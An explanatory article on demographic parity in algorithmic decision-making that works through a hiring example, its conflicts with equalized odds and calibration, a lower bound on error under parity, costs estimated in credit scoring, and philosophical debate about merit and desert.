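# Demographic parity and the conditions that justify it

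## What does demographic parity demand?

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for rules that make decisions about people. A rule satisfies it by selecting the same share of every group, with groups defined by race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. If an employer's screening software sends 30% of male applicants to interview, parity requires it to send 30% of female applicants too. Statisticians and computer scientists also call the criterion statistical parity or independence. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), a survey of such criteria, adds the names "equal acceptance rate" and "group fairness". The criterion applies to human committees as well as computer programs, though most of the formal work on it comes from machine learning, where a program learns a decision rule from past cases.

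### A hiring example

Suppose a firm has 1,000 similar jobs and receives 2,000 applications, 1,000 from each of two groups. Group membership is the protected attribute, A, a characteristic that decisions should not depend on. A is 0 for applicants in group 0 and 1 for those in group 1. The firm wants to know who would do the job well. This outcome is the target, Y, which is 1 for a person who would. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1, written P(Y=1 | A=a) and read "the probability that Y is 1, given that A is a". In group 0, 600 applicants would do the job well, and in group 1, 400 would, so the base rates are 60% and 40%.

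The firm cannot see the target when it decides. It has the applicants' forms and records of earlier employees. Each employee record includes a label, which is a recorded stand-in for the target, such as a manager's rating. Labels vary in quality. A college's record of whom it admitted reflects only the judgement of its admissions staff, as Makhlouf and colleagues point out, whereas a record of who later graduated with high marks is an outcome that the college can observe. Measurement bias occurs when errors in labels or other recorded features make groups look more different, or more alike, than they are. If managers underrate good workers from group 1, the labels might show a base rate of 30% for that group when the true figure is 40%.

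The decision, D, is the yes or no that each applicant receives, with D = 1 for selected. A group's selection rate is P(D=1 | A=a), and parity is the equation

P(D=1 | A=0) = P(D=1 | A=1).

With 1,000 jobs and two groups of equal size, the firm must take 500 people from each. The people it selects then have the same group make-up as the people who applied, so knowing only whether an applicant got the job doesn't help anyone guess the applicant's group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) showed this for a more general case.

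Selection can be unwelcome, since *D* can also stand for a rejection or an investigation. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives the example of Dutch checks on whether students who received a government grant were entitled to it, where the concern is that profiling selects one group too often.

The equation does not include the target Y. This makes parity easy to check, since an auditor needs only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) counts this as a practical advantage, because the true outcome, such as being a good employee, is often hard to define, let alone measure. But parity also doesn't constrain who gets the job within each group. The firm could interview group 0 carefully and fill the other 500 posts by picking applicants from group 1 at random. Parity would hold exactly,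 though only about 200 of those 500 would do the job well.

### Gaps, ratios, conditions and scores

Few rules achieve parity exactly, so analysts measure how far a rule is from it. The gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, and the ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher. A perfect predictor, a hypothetical rule whose decision always equals the true outcome, would select 600 people from group 0 and 400 from group 1, for a gap of 20 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67.

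The gap and the ratio between two groups' selection rates can give quite different impressions of the same rule. If a firm selects 3% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is only two points, but members of the favoured group are three times as likely to be selected. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, chose the gap because the usual statistical tests for two proportions are based on it. They conceded that one could argue similarly for the ratio. The ratio seems more informative for jobs that few applicants get.

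Conditional parity is a looser demand. It requires equal selection rates only among people who share some stated legitimate characteristic W:

P(D=1 | A=0, W=w) = P(D=1 | A=1, W=w), for every value w.

Suppose the job involves wiring, and 700 applicants in group 0 hold an electrician's certificate, compared with 300 in group 1. The firm selects 80% of certificate holders and 20% of everyone else, whatever their group, so conditional parity holds. But the overall selection rates are 62% and 38%, so demographic parity fails by 24 percentage points.

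Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, show how much the condition can matter. In 1973, men who applied were more likely than women to get in. But when researchers looked at each department separately, only four of 85 showed a bias against women, and six showed one against men, according to *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness. Women had tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into.

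Such a finding clears the institution only if it is legitimate to condition on W. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, warn against conditioning on the mechanism of discrimination. For example, an employer who wants to keep a group out can demand more schooling than the job needs, and an audit that compares only people with equal schooling will then find nothing wrong. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) points out that mathematics cannot settle which characteristics are legitimate, so the justification has to come from law or knowledge of the field. It adds that the chosen variables can themselves carry past unfairness.

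Many rules first give each person a score, R, and then select everyone above a cut-off. Parity for scores requires the whole distribution of R to be the same in both groups, so that P(R>t | A=0) = P(R>t | A=1) at every cut-off t. A firm can then move its cut-off and keep parity, provided it uses the same cut-off for everyone. Equal averages do not guarantee parity at every cut-off. If both groups average 50 but the scores of group 0 spread more widely, a cut-off of 80 will usually favour group 0.

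### Three criteria that do mention the target

*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) treats conditional parity as a general criterion that includes others as special cases. It reduces to demographic parity when there is no conditioning variable, and to equalized odds when the conditioning variable W is the target Y. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds as a replacement for demographic parity.

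Equalized odds requires two equalities:

P(D=1 | A=0, Y=1) = P(D=1 | A=1, Y=1)

P(D=1 | A=0, Y=0) = P(D=1 | A=1, Y=0).

The top line concerns the true positive rate, which is the share the rule selects among people who would do the job well. The bottom line concerns the false positive rate, which is the share it selects among people who would not. Equal opportunity keeps only the top line. It requires that truly qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups, but it does not constrain how the rule treats unqualified people.

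Calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same actual success rate in every group, so that P(Y=1 | R=r, A=0) = P(Y=1 | R=r, A=1) for each r. In many textbooks, calibration also requires the score to equal that rate, so that 0.7 means a 70% chance of success, but a firm can arrange this by renumbering the scores. For a yes-or-no decision with no score, one can treat "selected" and "rejected" as the only two scores.

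Suppose, then, that the firm makes these decisions.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well, selected | 450 | 300 |
| Would do the job well, rejected | 150 | 100 |
| Would not do it well, selected | 50 | 200 |
| Would not do it well, rejected | 350 | 400 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The firm selects 500 people from each group, so parity holds. It selects 75% of the qualified people in each group (450 of 600 in group 0 and 300 of 400 in group 1), so equal opportunity also holds. Equalized odds fails because the false positive rate is 12.5% for group 0 (50 of 400) and 33% for group 1 (200 of 600). Calibration also fails. Among the people selected, 90% of group 0 will succeed, compared with 60% of group 1. Among the people rejected, 30% of group 0 would have succeeded, compared with 20% of group 1.

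Parity and equal opportunity coincide in this table only because of how the firm chose. In an admissions example from Google's teaching module *Fairness*, a model accepts 16 of 80 majority candidates and 4 of 20 minority candidates, which is 20% of each group. But 35 of the majority candidates and 15 of the minority candidates are qualified, so a qualified majority applicant has a 46% chance of a place, while a qualified minority applicant has a 27% chance.

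Equalized odds can also hold without parity. The perfect predictor makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds, equal opportunity and calibration, but it still selects 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Fairlearn's guide is wrong to describe equalized odds as stricter than parity, because a rule can satisfy equalized odds and fail parity when base rates differ.

### Why leaving the attribute out does not work

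Deleting the protected attribute from the data usually fails to produce parity, because other features carry the same information. Researchers call such features redundant encodings.

Many features that are each weakly correlated with group membership can together identify a person's group accurately. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States were slightly correlated with being female, but too weakly to identify anyone's sex. If a feature's average differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, guessing a person's group from that feature alone is right about 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Adding together a hundred independent features of the same kind raises this to 84%, and four hundred raise it to about 98%. A browsing history can easily contain that many. A program that becomes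 more accurate by using group membership will therefore reconstruct something close to it from such features, even if nobody intended this.

Kamiran and Calders call the result the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods in order to exclude residents by race. They tested a stronger version of deletion, which removes the attribute and the features most correlated with it, and used it as the baseline for their other methods.

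A rule that ignores the attribute can also violate demographic parity simply because the base rates differ, as they do in the hiring example. Any features that predict job performance well will be more common in group 0, so a rule that uses them will tend to select more people from group 0. This would happen even if no feature carried information about the attribute apart from its link to job performance.

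### How to impose parity

So a decision-maker who wants parity generally has to impose it, and can intervene before, during or after training.

Some methods change the data before training. Kamiran and Calders describe several, and two of them can be illustrated with the hiring example if the firm's past records have the same 60% and 40% rates of positive labels. In "massaging", the firm would switch 100 labels in group 0 from good to bad and 100 in group 1 from bad to good, so that each group has 500 of each. It would choose the cases nearest the borderline, using a program that ranks people by how likely a positive label is. In "reweighing", the firm would keep the labels but give some records more weight than others. Each good worker from group 0 and each poor one from group 1 gets a weight of 5/6, and every other record gets 5/4. The weighted total of good workers is then 500 in both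 groups. In their experiments, massaging and a related method of resampling borderline cases reduced the gap effectively with a small loss of accuracy. These methods don't guarantee parity on new applicants, since the program may still learn a rule that treats the two groups unequally.

During training, the firm can penalise the gap directly. A program ordinarily looks for the rule with the fewest errors. Under a penalty it looks instead for the rule that minimises

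error + λ × |P(D=1 | A=0) − P(D=1 | A=1)|,

where λ is a number that the firm picks. At λ = 0 the gap costs nothing, and as λ grows the program gives up more accuracy to close it. Barocas and colleagues note that intervening at this stage can give the best results for a given level of fairness, but it requires access to the raw data and the training process, and the methods tend to suit only particular kinds of model.

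A firm that bought its scoring software can still set a separate threshold for each group. To select half of each group, it sets each group's threshold at that group's median score. Hardt and colleagues applied the same idea to US credit scores, choosing a threshold for each racial group so that an equal fraction of each would qualify for a loan. The method is simple and works on any score, but a common objection is that it openly treats two people with identical scores differently because of their group. Using the attribute less visibly, inside a more complicated procedure, does not fully avoid this objection. Mitchell and colleagues (2018) report in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that the most useful rule under a parity constraint generally uses the attribute twice, to estimate each person's chances and to set the thresholds.

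### Where the criterion came from

Demographic parity entered machine learning as a response to bad labels. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy looked for accurate models whose predictions were independent of a given attribute. They were concerned with training data that had "unjustified dependencies" between attribute and label, for instance because a biased process had produced the labels. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), Calders and Verwer adapted naive Bayes, a simple and popular kind of classifier, to the same end. One of their methods treats the unbiased label as a hidden quantity and tries to infer it.

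Dwork and colleagues then formally defined statistical parity, with a tolerance for small gaps, and argued in the same paper that it was inadequate as a general account of fairness. But they granted that it neutralises redundant encodings, and they developed a method, called "fair affirmative action", to enforce it while treating similar members of the same group similarly.

The idea is older than machine learning. Researchers on educational testing debated similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, and according to Barocas and colleagues, independence is among the four criteria that Richard Darlington set out in 1971. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline for hiring, under which a selection ratio below 0.8 is a first sign of possible discrimination.

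### The irrelevance condition

The early papers assumed that the dependence between attribute and label was unjustified. The irrelevance condition turns that assumption into a requirement, so a decision-maker should impose parity only with strong evidence that the protected attribute is irrelevant to the target. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) comes close to this condition. It advises against strict enforcement unless conditions across the groups are "sufficiently equal", as when applicants have similar qualifications, but accepts that parity may be a long-term goal. Makhlouf and colleagues find parity appealing when no other consideration is relevant to the decision. Neither work sets a standard of proof, although the irrelevance condition depends heavily on what counts as strong evidence.

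The meaning of "irrelevant" is also unclear. On the plainest reading, it means that the groups have equal base rates, so the firm's 60% and 40% rule parity out. On another reading, the attribute is irrelevant if it adds no information once the firm knows an applicant's training and experience. This could be true even if the base rates differ, because the groups had different schooling. The firm also sees only labels, not the true base rates. If managers have been unfair enough, the labels could show 60% and 40% when the true rate is 50% in both groups.

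On the plain reading, the condition also limits parity to correcting mistakes. If base rates really are equal, a perfect predictor already selects both groups at the same rate, so imposing parity changes decisions only where the rule or its labels are in error. Defenders of parity often want it to do more. Fairlearn's guide says that using parity assumes either that the data misrepresent the world or that they accurately represent a world that is itself unjust. The irrelevance condition allows for misleading data but not for an accurate record of injustice, where the attribute does predict the target and someone may still think that the firm should hire 500 from each group.

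## Why does parity cost accuracy when groups differ on the target?

In the hiring example, a perfect predictor fills the 1,000 jobs by selecting 600 people from group 0 and 400 from group 1. Parity requires the firm to select 500 from each group instead. Even if the firm knows who would do well, it has to turn away 100 good candidates from group 0 and hire 100 people from group 1 who would do the job badly. The error rate is then 10% in each group.

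Changing the number of jobs does not help. If the firm selected 60% of each group, it would make no mistakes in group 0 but would take 200 poor candidates from group 1. At 40%, it would turn away 200 good candidates from group 0. At any common selection rate between 40% and 60%, the two groups' error rates add up to 20%, and outside that range the total is higher. At 30%, for example, the firm would turn away 300 good candidates from group 0 and 100 from group 1.

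### A lower bound on error

Hardt and colleagues objected to parity partly because it rules out the perfect predictor, which they thought could "hardly be considered discriminatory", since its decisions match the actual outcomes. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that for any decision rule that satisfies parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

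The proof is short. Write p₀ and p₁ for the base rates, s for the selection rate that the groups share under parity, and E₀ and E₁ for the error rates. Consider group 0 on its own. A rule that made no mistakes would have a selection rate equal to the base rate. Each good candidate it rejects lowers the number selected by one, and each poor candidate it selects raises the number by one. These mistakes can cancel out, but they cannot move the selection rate further from the base rate than the error rate itself. The same is true of group 1, so

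|p₀ − s| ≤ E₀ and |s − p₁| ≤ E₁.

Going from p₀ to p₁ by way of s cannot be shorter than going directly. Therefore

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − s| + |s − p₁| ≤ E₀ + E₁.

The firm's base rates differ by 20 percentage points and its error rate is 10% in each group. The two error rates add up to 20%, which equals the bound, so no rule that satisfies parity can have a lower total. The bound also implies that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which is 10% here.

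Most rules do worse than the bound. To meet it, a firm must choose a selection rate between the two base rates, reject no good candidates from group 1 and select no poor ones from group 0. The firm in the earlier table of decisions also selected 500 people from each group, but it misclassified 20% of group 0 and 30% of group 1.

A rule that only approximates parity has two selection rates, s₀ and s₁. The route from p₀ to p₁ then has an extra leg, from s₀ to s₁, whose length is the parity gap. So the bound falls by the size of the gap:

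E₀ + E₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − |s₀ − s₁|.

If the firm takes 550 people from group 0 and 450 from group 1, the gap is 10 points and the error rate is 5% in each group. This again meets the bound exactly. Once the firm tolerates a gap of 20 points, it can use the perfect predictor.

Base rates often differ substantially between groups in real data. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reports the differences in three datasets commonly used to test fairness methods. In Adult, a set of US census records, the shares of men and women earning over $50,000 differ by 19.9 percentage points. In COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants, the shares of Black and white defendants who reoffended within two years differ by 13.2 points. In Californian census data from 2018, the shares of white and non-white respondents with high incomes differ by 8.6 points. Under exact parity, at least one group must have an error rate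 of at least half the difference, which is about 10% in Adult, 7% in COMPAS and 4% in the Californian data.

But these figures are minimum error rates, and an ordinary model may exceed them even without a fairness constraint. Zhao and Gordon's experiment illustrates this. They trained one neural network to predict income in the Adult data, and a second to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation. They penalised the first network when the second predicted sex well, then increased the weight on this penalty.

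| Weight on the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 |

In Zhao and Gordon's version of the data, the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so the bound was 19.7%. The ordinary network was already well above it, at 27.5%, so the theorem did not imply that parity would add any error. Lighter penalties closed most of the parity gap while adding less than one percentage point of overall error. The heaviest penalty then added 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.4 points, which looks more like the result of a badly chosen setting than a necessary effect of parity. Zhao and Gordon regard the results as consistent with their theory, and they are, but error rates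 this far above the bound are a weak test of it.

### Equal base rates

When base rates are equal, the bound is zero. This supports the irrelevance condition on its plainest reading, since the firm would not have to give up any good candidates for parity if it could identify them.

Even when base rates are equal, parity can still reduce accuracy if the firm knows less about one group. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, 40% of whom are good, and the firm can tell from the application forms exactly who is good in group 0 but nothing about who is good in group 1. The most accurate rule selects the 400 good candidates from group 0 and nobody from group 1, since any applicant from group 1 is more likely to do badly than well. Its error rate is zero in group 0 and 40% in group 1. The most accurate rule under parity selects the same 400 people from group 0 and picks 400 from group 1 at random.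 About 160 of those picked from group 1 will be good, and the error rate in that group rises to 48%. Many people would accept this loss of accuracy, because the alternative shuts out a whole group that is just as capable, only because the firm's forms are uninformative about its members.

These calculations count errors in predicting the true target. If the firm measures accuracy against biased labels, a rule that seems to lose accuracy may lead to better decisions.

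### When one group is small

Zhao and Gordon's bound gives both groups the same weight, whereas overall error weights them by size. So a rule can have low overall error and still have a high error rate for a small group.

Suppose 1,900 people apply from group 0 and 100 from group 1, with base rates of 60% and 40% as before, and the firm can hire as many people as it likes. If it knows who is good, the most accurate way to reach parity is to hire all the good candidates from group 0 and no others, then hire 60% of group 1 as well. That means hiring the 40 good candidates from group 1 and 20 poor ones. Those 20 mistakes give an error rate of 1% across all 2,000 applicants and 20% within group 1.

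The smaller group has in effect received the larger group's selection rate. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) found a related problem in training in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*. When one group supplies most of the data, standard penalties on the parity gap can bias the learned rule towards that group's outcome. The paper proposes a training method that is less sensitive to each group's share of the data.

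### When the firm has only estimates

A real firm has to work with each applicant's estimated chance of doing the job well. With no fairness constraint, and if it can hire as many people as it likes, the most accurate rule selects everyone whose chance is at least 50%. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the thresholds that minimise error for a permitted parity gap. If group 0 would otherwise have the higher selection rate, they are

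group 0: 1/2 + λ/(2π₀)

group 1: 1/2 − λ/(2π₁),

where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of all applicants. The number λ is the price on the gap, as in the penalty described earlier, and it rises as the permitted gap shrinks. With equally large groups and λ = 0.04, the thresholds are 54% and 46%. If group 1 makes up only a tenth of the applicants, the same λ gives thresholds of 52% and 30%. The smaller group's threshold moves much further because changing its selection rate by one point affects fewer people, and so adds fewer mistakes to the total.

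The formula also shows why the first steps towards parity usually reduce accuracy only slightly. If an applicant has a 50% chance, the firm expects the same number of mistakes whether it selects or rejects them. Selecting someone with a 46% chance means 0.54 expected mistakes, compared with 0.46 for rejecting them, so it adds 0.08 of a mistake. As the thresholds move apart, each further change adds more. A perfect predictor has no borderline cases, so every change the firm makes for parity, including the first, adds a full mistake.

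*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) studies the Pareto frontier, the set of rules that cannot become fairer without performing worse, or perform better without becoming less fair. It proves that for parity and many other group criteria, every rule on the frontier applies a separate threshold to each group, whether the method intervenes before, during or after training. The frontier's position depends on how the estimated chances are distributed in each group and on what the decision-maker gains or loses from each outcome. A firm can therefore improve this trade-off by learning more about its applicants, but once it is on the frontier, it cannot do so by switching to another fairness algorithm.

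The best rule under parity always selects the people with the highest chances in each group, although parity itself does not require this. Wilms and Heitz found that under some fairness criteria that account for how a wrong decision affects the person concerned, the best rule instead selects the people with the lowest chances in one group.

Wilms and Heitz also compared their thresholds with an existing algorithm that has no access to the protected attribute. They tested both on 40,222 records from the Adult data. When the parity gap fell to five points, the algorithm had still learned approximately separate thresholds for the two groups, but its rule was less accurate than theirs. They expect other algorithms to behave similarly but call their evidence anecdotal. If they are right, the objection to openly using different thresholds also applies to many methods that appear to avoid them.

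### The conflict with equalized odds

Equalized odds allows the perfect predictor, so one might hope to satisfy it and parity together. An identity that links selection rates to base rates shows when this is possible. Everyone whom a rule selects is either qualified or unqualified, so for each group

selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate),

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. In the earlier table of decisions, group 0 has a selection rate of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.5, and group 1 has 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.333 × 0.6 = 0.5. The firm compensated for the lower base rate in group 1 by selecting more of its unqualified members.

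Equalized odds forbids that, because it gives both groups the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's identity from the other's then gives

difference in selection rates = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR).

Parity requires the left side to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified people, and the rule is no better than a lottery. For the firm, a rule with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups would select 52% of group 0 and 38% of group 1. A better rule has a larger difference between TPR and FPR, so under equalized odds the parity gap grows as prediction improves. With a perfect predictor, the gap equals the 20-point difference in base rates.

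Parity for scores conflicts with calibration for a similar reason. If each score corresponds to the same success rate in both groups, and both groups have the same distribution of scores, then the groups must have the same base rate.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, by researchers at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, illustrates the conflict with an invented bank that chooses which mortgage applications to investigate further. Of 6,000 applicants with long work experience, 2,000 would repay on time, a base rate of 33%. Of 2,000 young workers, only 200 would, a base rate of 10%. The table shows the share of each group that four possible rules select, with experienced workers first.

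| Rule | Selected among those who would repay | Selected among those who would not | Selected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| C | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| D | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |

Rule A satisfies both criteria, but the bank might as well draw names from a hat. Rule B is useful and satisfies equalized odds, but it selects experienced workers more often. Rule C achieves parity by selecting a larger share of the young workers who would not repay. Rule D achieves it by passing over more than half of the experienced workers who would repay, while selecting 80% of the young ones who would. (C makes fewer mistakes than B, but only because the example assumes a better classifier for it. Parity is not the cause.)

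The researchers therefore advise checking for a difference in base rates before enforcing parity or relying on it in an audit. An auditor who looks only at selection rates would pass rules A, C and D and flag only rule B, although B is the only rule that is both better than a lottery and treats equally qualified people alike. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because auditors often turn to parity when they have no reliable record of the target, and without one they can't measure base rates either. The researchers suggest that auditors at least try to estimate whether a difference is likely.

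*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports experiments on four standard datasets in which greater accuracy reduced a measure of total unfairness, while existing fairness methods only moved unfairness from one metric to another. These results are compatible with the identity above, even though they seem to show accuracy and fairness improving together, because total unfairness can fall while the parity gap grows.

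### The cost to a lender

The best-known estimate of parity's financial cost comes from the 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. They used a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and divided the borrowers into four racial groups. Borrowers counted as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers at a given score do not default, as it would if it gained $18 on each borrower who repaid and lost $82 on each who defaulted. They then calculated the most profitable thresholds under several constraints and compared the resulting profits with what the lender could earn by setting each group's threshold freely.

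| Constraint | How the lender decides | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

Parity cost the lender about 30% of its profit, more than four times as much as equal opportunity did. Equalized odds was expensive for a different reason. The scores predicted default better for white borrowers than for minorities, and equalized odds requires the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict.

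Neither the single threshold nor parity gave equally reliable borrowers the same chance of a loan. Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters under the single threshold, and an easier time under parity.

The 30% figure depends heavily on the set-up. The cut-off comes from a score of 620, which lenders commonly used for prime-rate loans. About 18% of people with that score defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on any particular new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account because it made the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. A lender concerned with its own new loans would have different costs, so it would lose a different amount from parity. The calculation also assumes that people's behaviour stays the same when the thresholds change, and it counts only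 the lender's profit, not the harm to borrowers from loans they cannot repay. The result is good evidence that parity can be much more expensive than equal opportunity, but not a reliable estimate of what parity would cost a bank today.

### Partial parity

The first steps towards parity often reduce accuracy the least, so a decision-maker might choose partial parity. If the firm takes 555 people from group 0 and 445 from group 1, the ratio of its selection rates is 0.80, just enough to meet the four-fifths guideline. If it can identify the good candidates, its error rate is 4.5% in each group, compared with 10% under full parity.

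Relaxing parity can preserve more accuracy when a program predicts a quantity, such as a salary. Parity then requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) let the distributions differ by up to a chosen tolerance. Their method compares people who rank equally within their own groups, such as the median member of each. They proved that, for two groups and one common measure of the difference between distributions, the best adjustment shrinks the gap in predictions by the same proportion at every rank.

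Closing half of the gap between the groups' predictions increases mean squared error by only a quarter as much as closing all of it. Suppose two equally large groups have predicted salaries averaging $60,000 and $40,000, and the gap is $20,000 at every rank. Full parity moves every prediction by $10,000. Closing half of the gap moves every prediction by $5,000, and because the error is squared, half the movement adds a quarter of the error.

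The accuracy lost to partial parity varies more in classification. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), halving the dependence between decisions and the protected attribute reduced accuracy on the Adult data by about 2%.

On the German credit data, *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* reports nearly the same improvement for the same loss of accuracy, but on another dataset the improvement reduced accuracy by nearly 33%. A firm therefore cannot assume that a compromise will reduce accuracy only slightly, and has to measure the trade-off on its own data.

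Newer tools make this easier. Sharma and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error at each permitted gap between groups, using only people's estimated chances of the target outcome and their group membership. A firm can then see how far its current method is from that minimum. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) aims to let users choose the balance between fairness and accuracy after training, without retraining the model for each setting.

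Another approach requires exact parity only at the scores where decisions are made. If a firm interviews everyone who scores above 70, equal shares of each group must score above 70, but the distributions can differ elsewhere. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) developed a method that equalises the groups at a few chosen scores or percentiles. They tested it on simulated data and on crime rates in 1,994 US communities. The method reduced the differences between groups around the chosen points and typically distorted the predictions less than full parity did.

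A firm that has equalised its groups only at 70 may lose parity as soon as it moves the cut-off to 80. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen points can hide disparities in the rest of the distribution, or let an organisation appear to comply without dealing with the underlying harm. They recommend that organisations publish the points they chose and test how much the results change with other points.

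## Does parity conflict with choosing people on merit?

For the sake of parity, the firm turns away 100 good candidates and knowingly gives their places to people who would do the job badly. These rejections appear only as errors in the accuracy figures, but the candidates have a stronger complaint. If the firm is supposed to choose on merit, it seems to have wronged them.

Whether parity conflicts with choosing people on merit depends on what merit means. People use the word to mean present ability (how well someone would do the job now), desert (what they have earned through effort or choice), or potential (how well they would have done under fair conditions). The target in the hiring example covers only present ability.

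*Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a similar range of views about equality of opportunity. On the narrow view, a decision-maker should treat people similarly if they are similar now. On the broad view, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, society should allow people of similar ability and ambition to achieve similar success. On the middle view, decision-makers should discount some present differences, such as those that past injustice caused.

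### What happens to the 100 candidates

If merit is present ability, parity conflicts with it. If merit is desert, the answer depends on how people came to be good at the job. If everyone had the same chance to train and the good candidates are those who took it, the 100 people from group 0 have earned places that their replacements have not. But if 100 people from group 1 studied just as hard at a school that taught them badly, then judged by effort, they deserve the jobs as much as the 100 from group 0 do. Parity gives more jobs to group 1, though it doesn't require the firm to choose these 100 people over other applicants from the group.

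The case for parity is strongest when merit means potential. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs, and equal schooling would have raised the base rate in group 1 from 40% to 60%. Then 600 of the 1,000 people in each group have the potential to do the job well. A firm that hires 500 of those 600 from each group gives all of them the same chance, five in six. A firm that uses the perfect predictor of present ability hires all 600 from group 0 but only 400 of the 600 from group 1.

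The firm would still have to identify the applicants with potential. Of the 600 applicants from group 1 who would do the job badly now, 200 have the potential to do it well. If the firm picks 100 of the 600 at random, only about 33 of those it picks will have that potential. It would also have to train the people it hires before they could do the job well.

### Predicting what people deserve

In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) propose using the "desert decision" as the target, meaning the decision a person rightfully deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. Past decisions are then a possibly biased label for it.

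Nobody records the desert decision, so the method needs three assumptions to recover it. Among people with the same relevant characteristics, desert must not depend on the protected attribute. Past decision-makers may have been unfair only by rejecting deserving people from the disadvantaged group or selecting undeserving people from the advantaged group. At least one characteristic must help predict desert without affecting how unfairly people were treated.

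Suppose a certificate is such a characteristic. In the disadvantaged group, past employers hired 40% of certificate holders and 20% of everyone else. In the advantaged group, they hired 64% and 37%. Under the assumptions, only one explanation fits all four figures. In both groups, 60% of certificate holders and 30% of other applicants deserved the job. Employers rejected a third of the deserving applicants from the disadvantaged group and hired a tenth of the undeserving ones from the advantaged group.

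A rule that predicts desert this way may not satisfy parity, since one group may have more certificate holders. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fairness constraint on predictions of biased decisions may only enforce a balance, without giving people what they deserve.

The method would fail in a firm that had already been favouring the disadvantaged group, because unfairness would then run in both directions. It also does not adjust for unfairness in the relevant characteristics themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' bank loan example, these include income and existing debt. Someone whose income is low because employers discriminated against them would, on this account, deserve the loan less. The method can therefore correct for unfair decisions by the bank, but not for unfairness that applicants had already faced.

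### Is a perfect predictor unfair?

The philosopher Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a predictor can be fair without satisfying parity. A perfect predictor violates parity whenever base rates differ between groups, but presumably isn't unfair just because they differ. Hedden uses a further example, with equal base rates, to reject every statistical criterion in the paper except calibration.

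Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, agrees that perfect prediction is enough for fair assessment, calling it the standard one might expect "on a biblical judgment day". Stewart evaluates a criterion by imagining that it holds for every possible way of dividing people into groups. If calibration holds for all of them, the predictor is perfect. Parity does much worse on this test, because each applicant could be a group of one, and equal hiring rates across those groups would require the firm to hire all 2,000 applicants or none.

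Defenders of parity can reply that they want it only for certain groups. *Relative notions of fairness* gives a reason to single some out: race and gender have limited people's access to jobs, education, credit and housing at the same time. If one employer rejected left-handed people, that would be arbitrary, but left-handed people could find work elsewhere. Defenders who reply this way base parity on particular social conditions, so they give up the claim that unequal selection rates are unfair in themselves.

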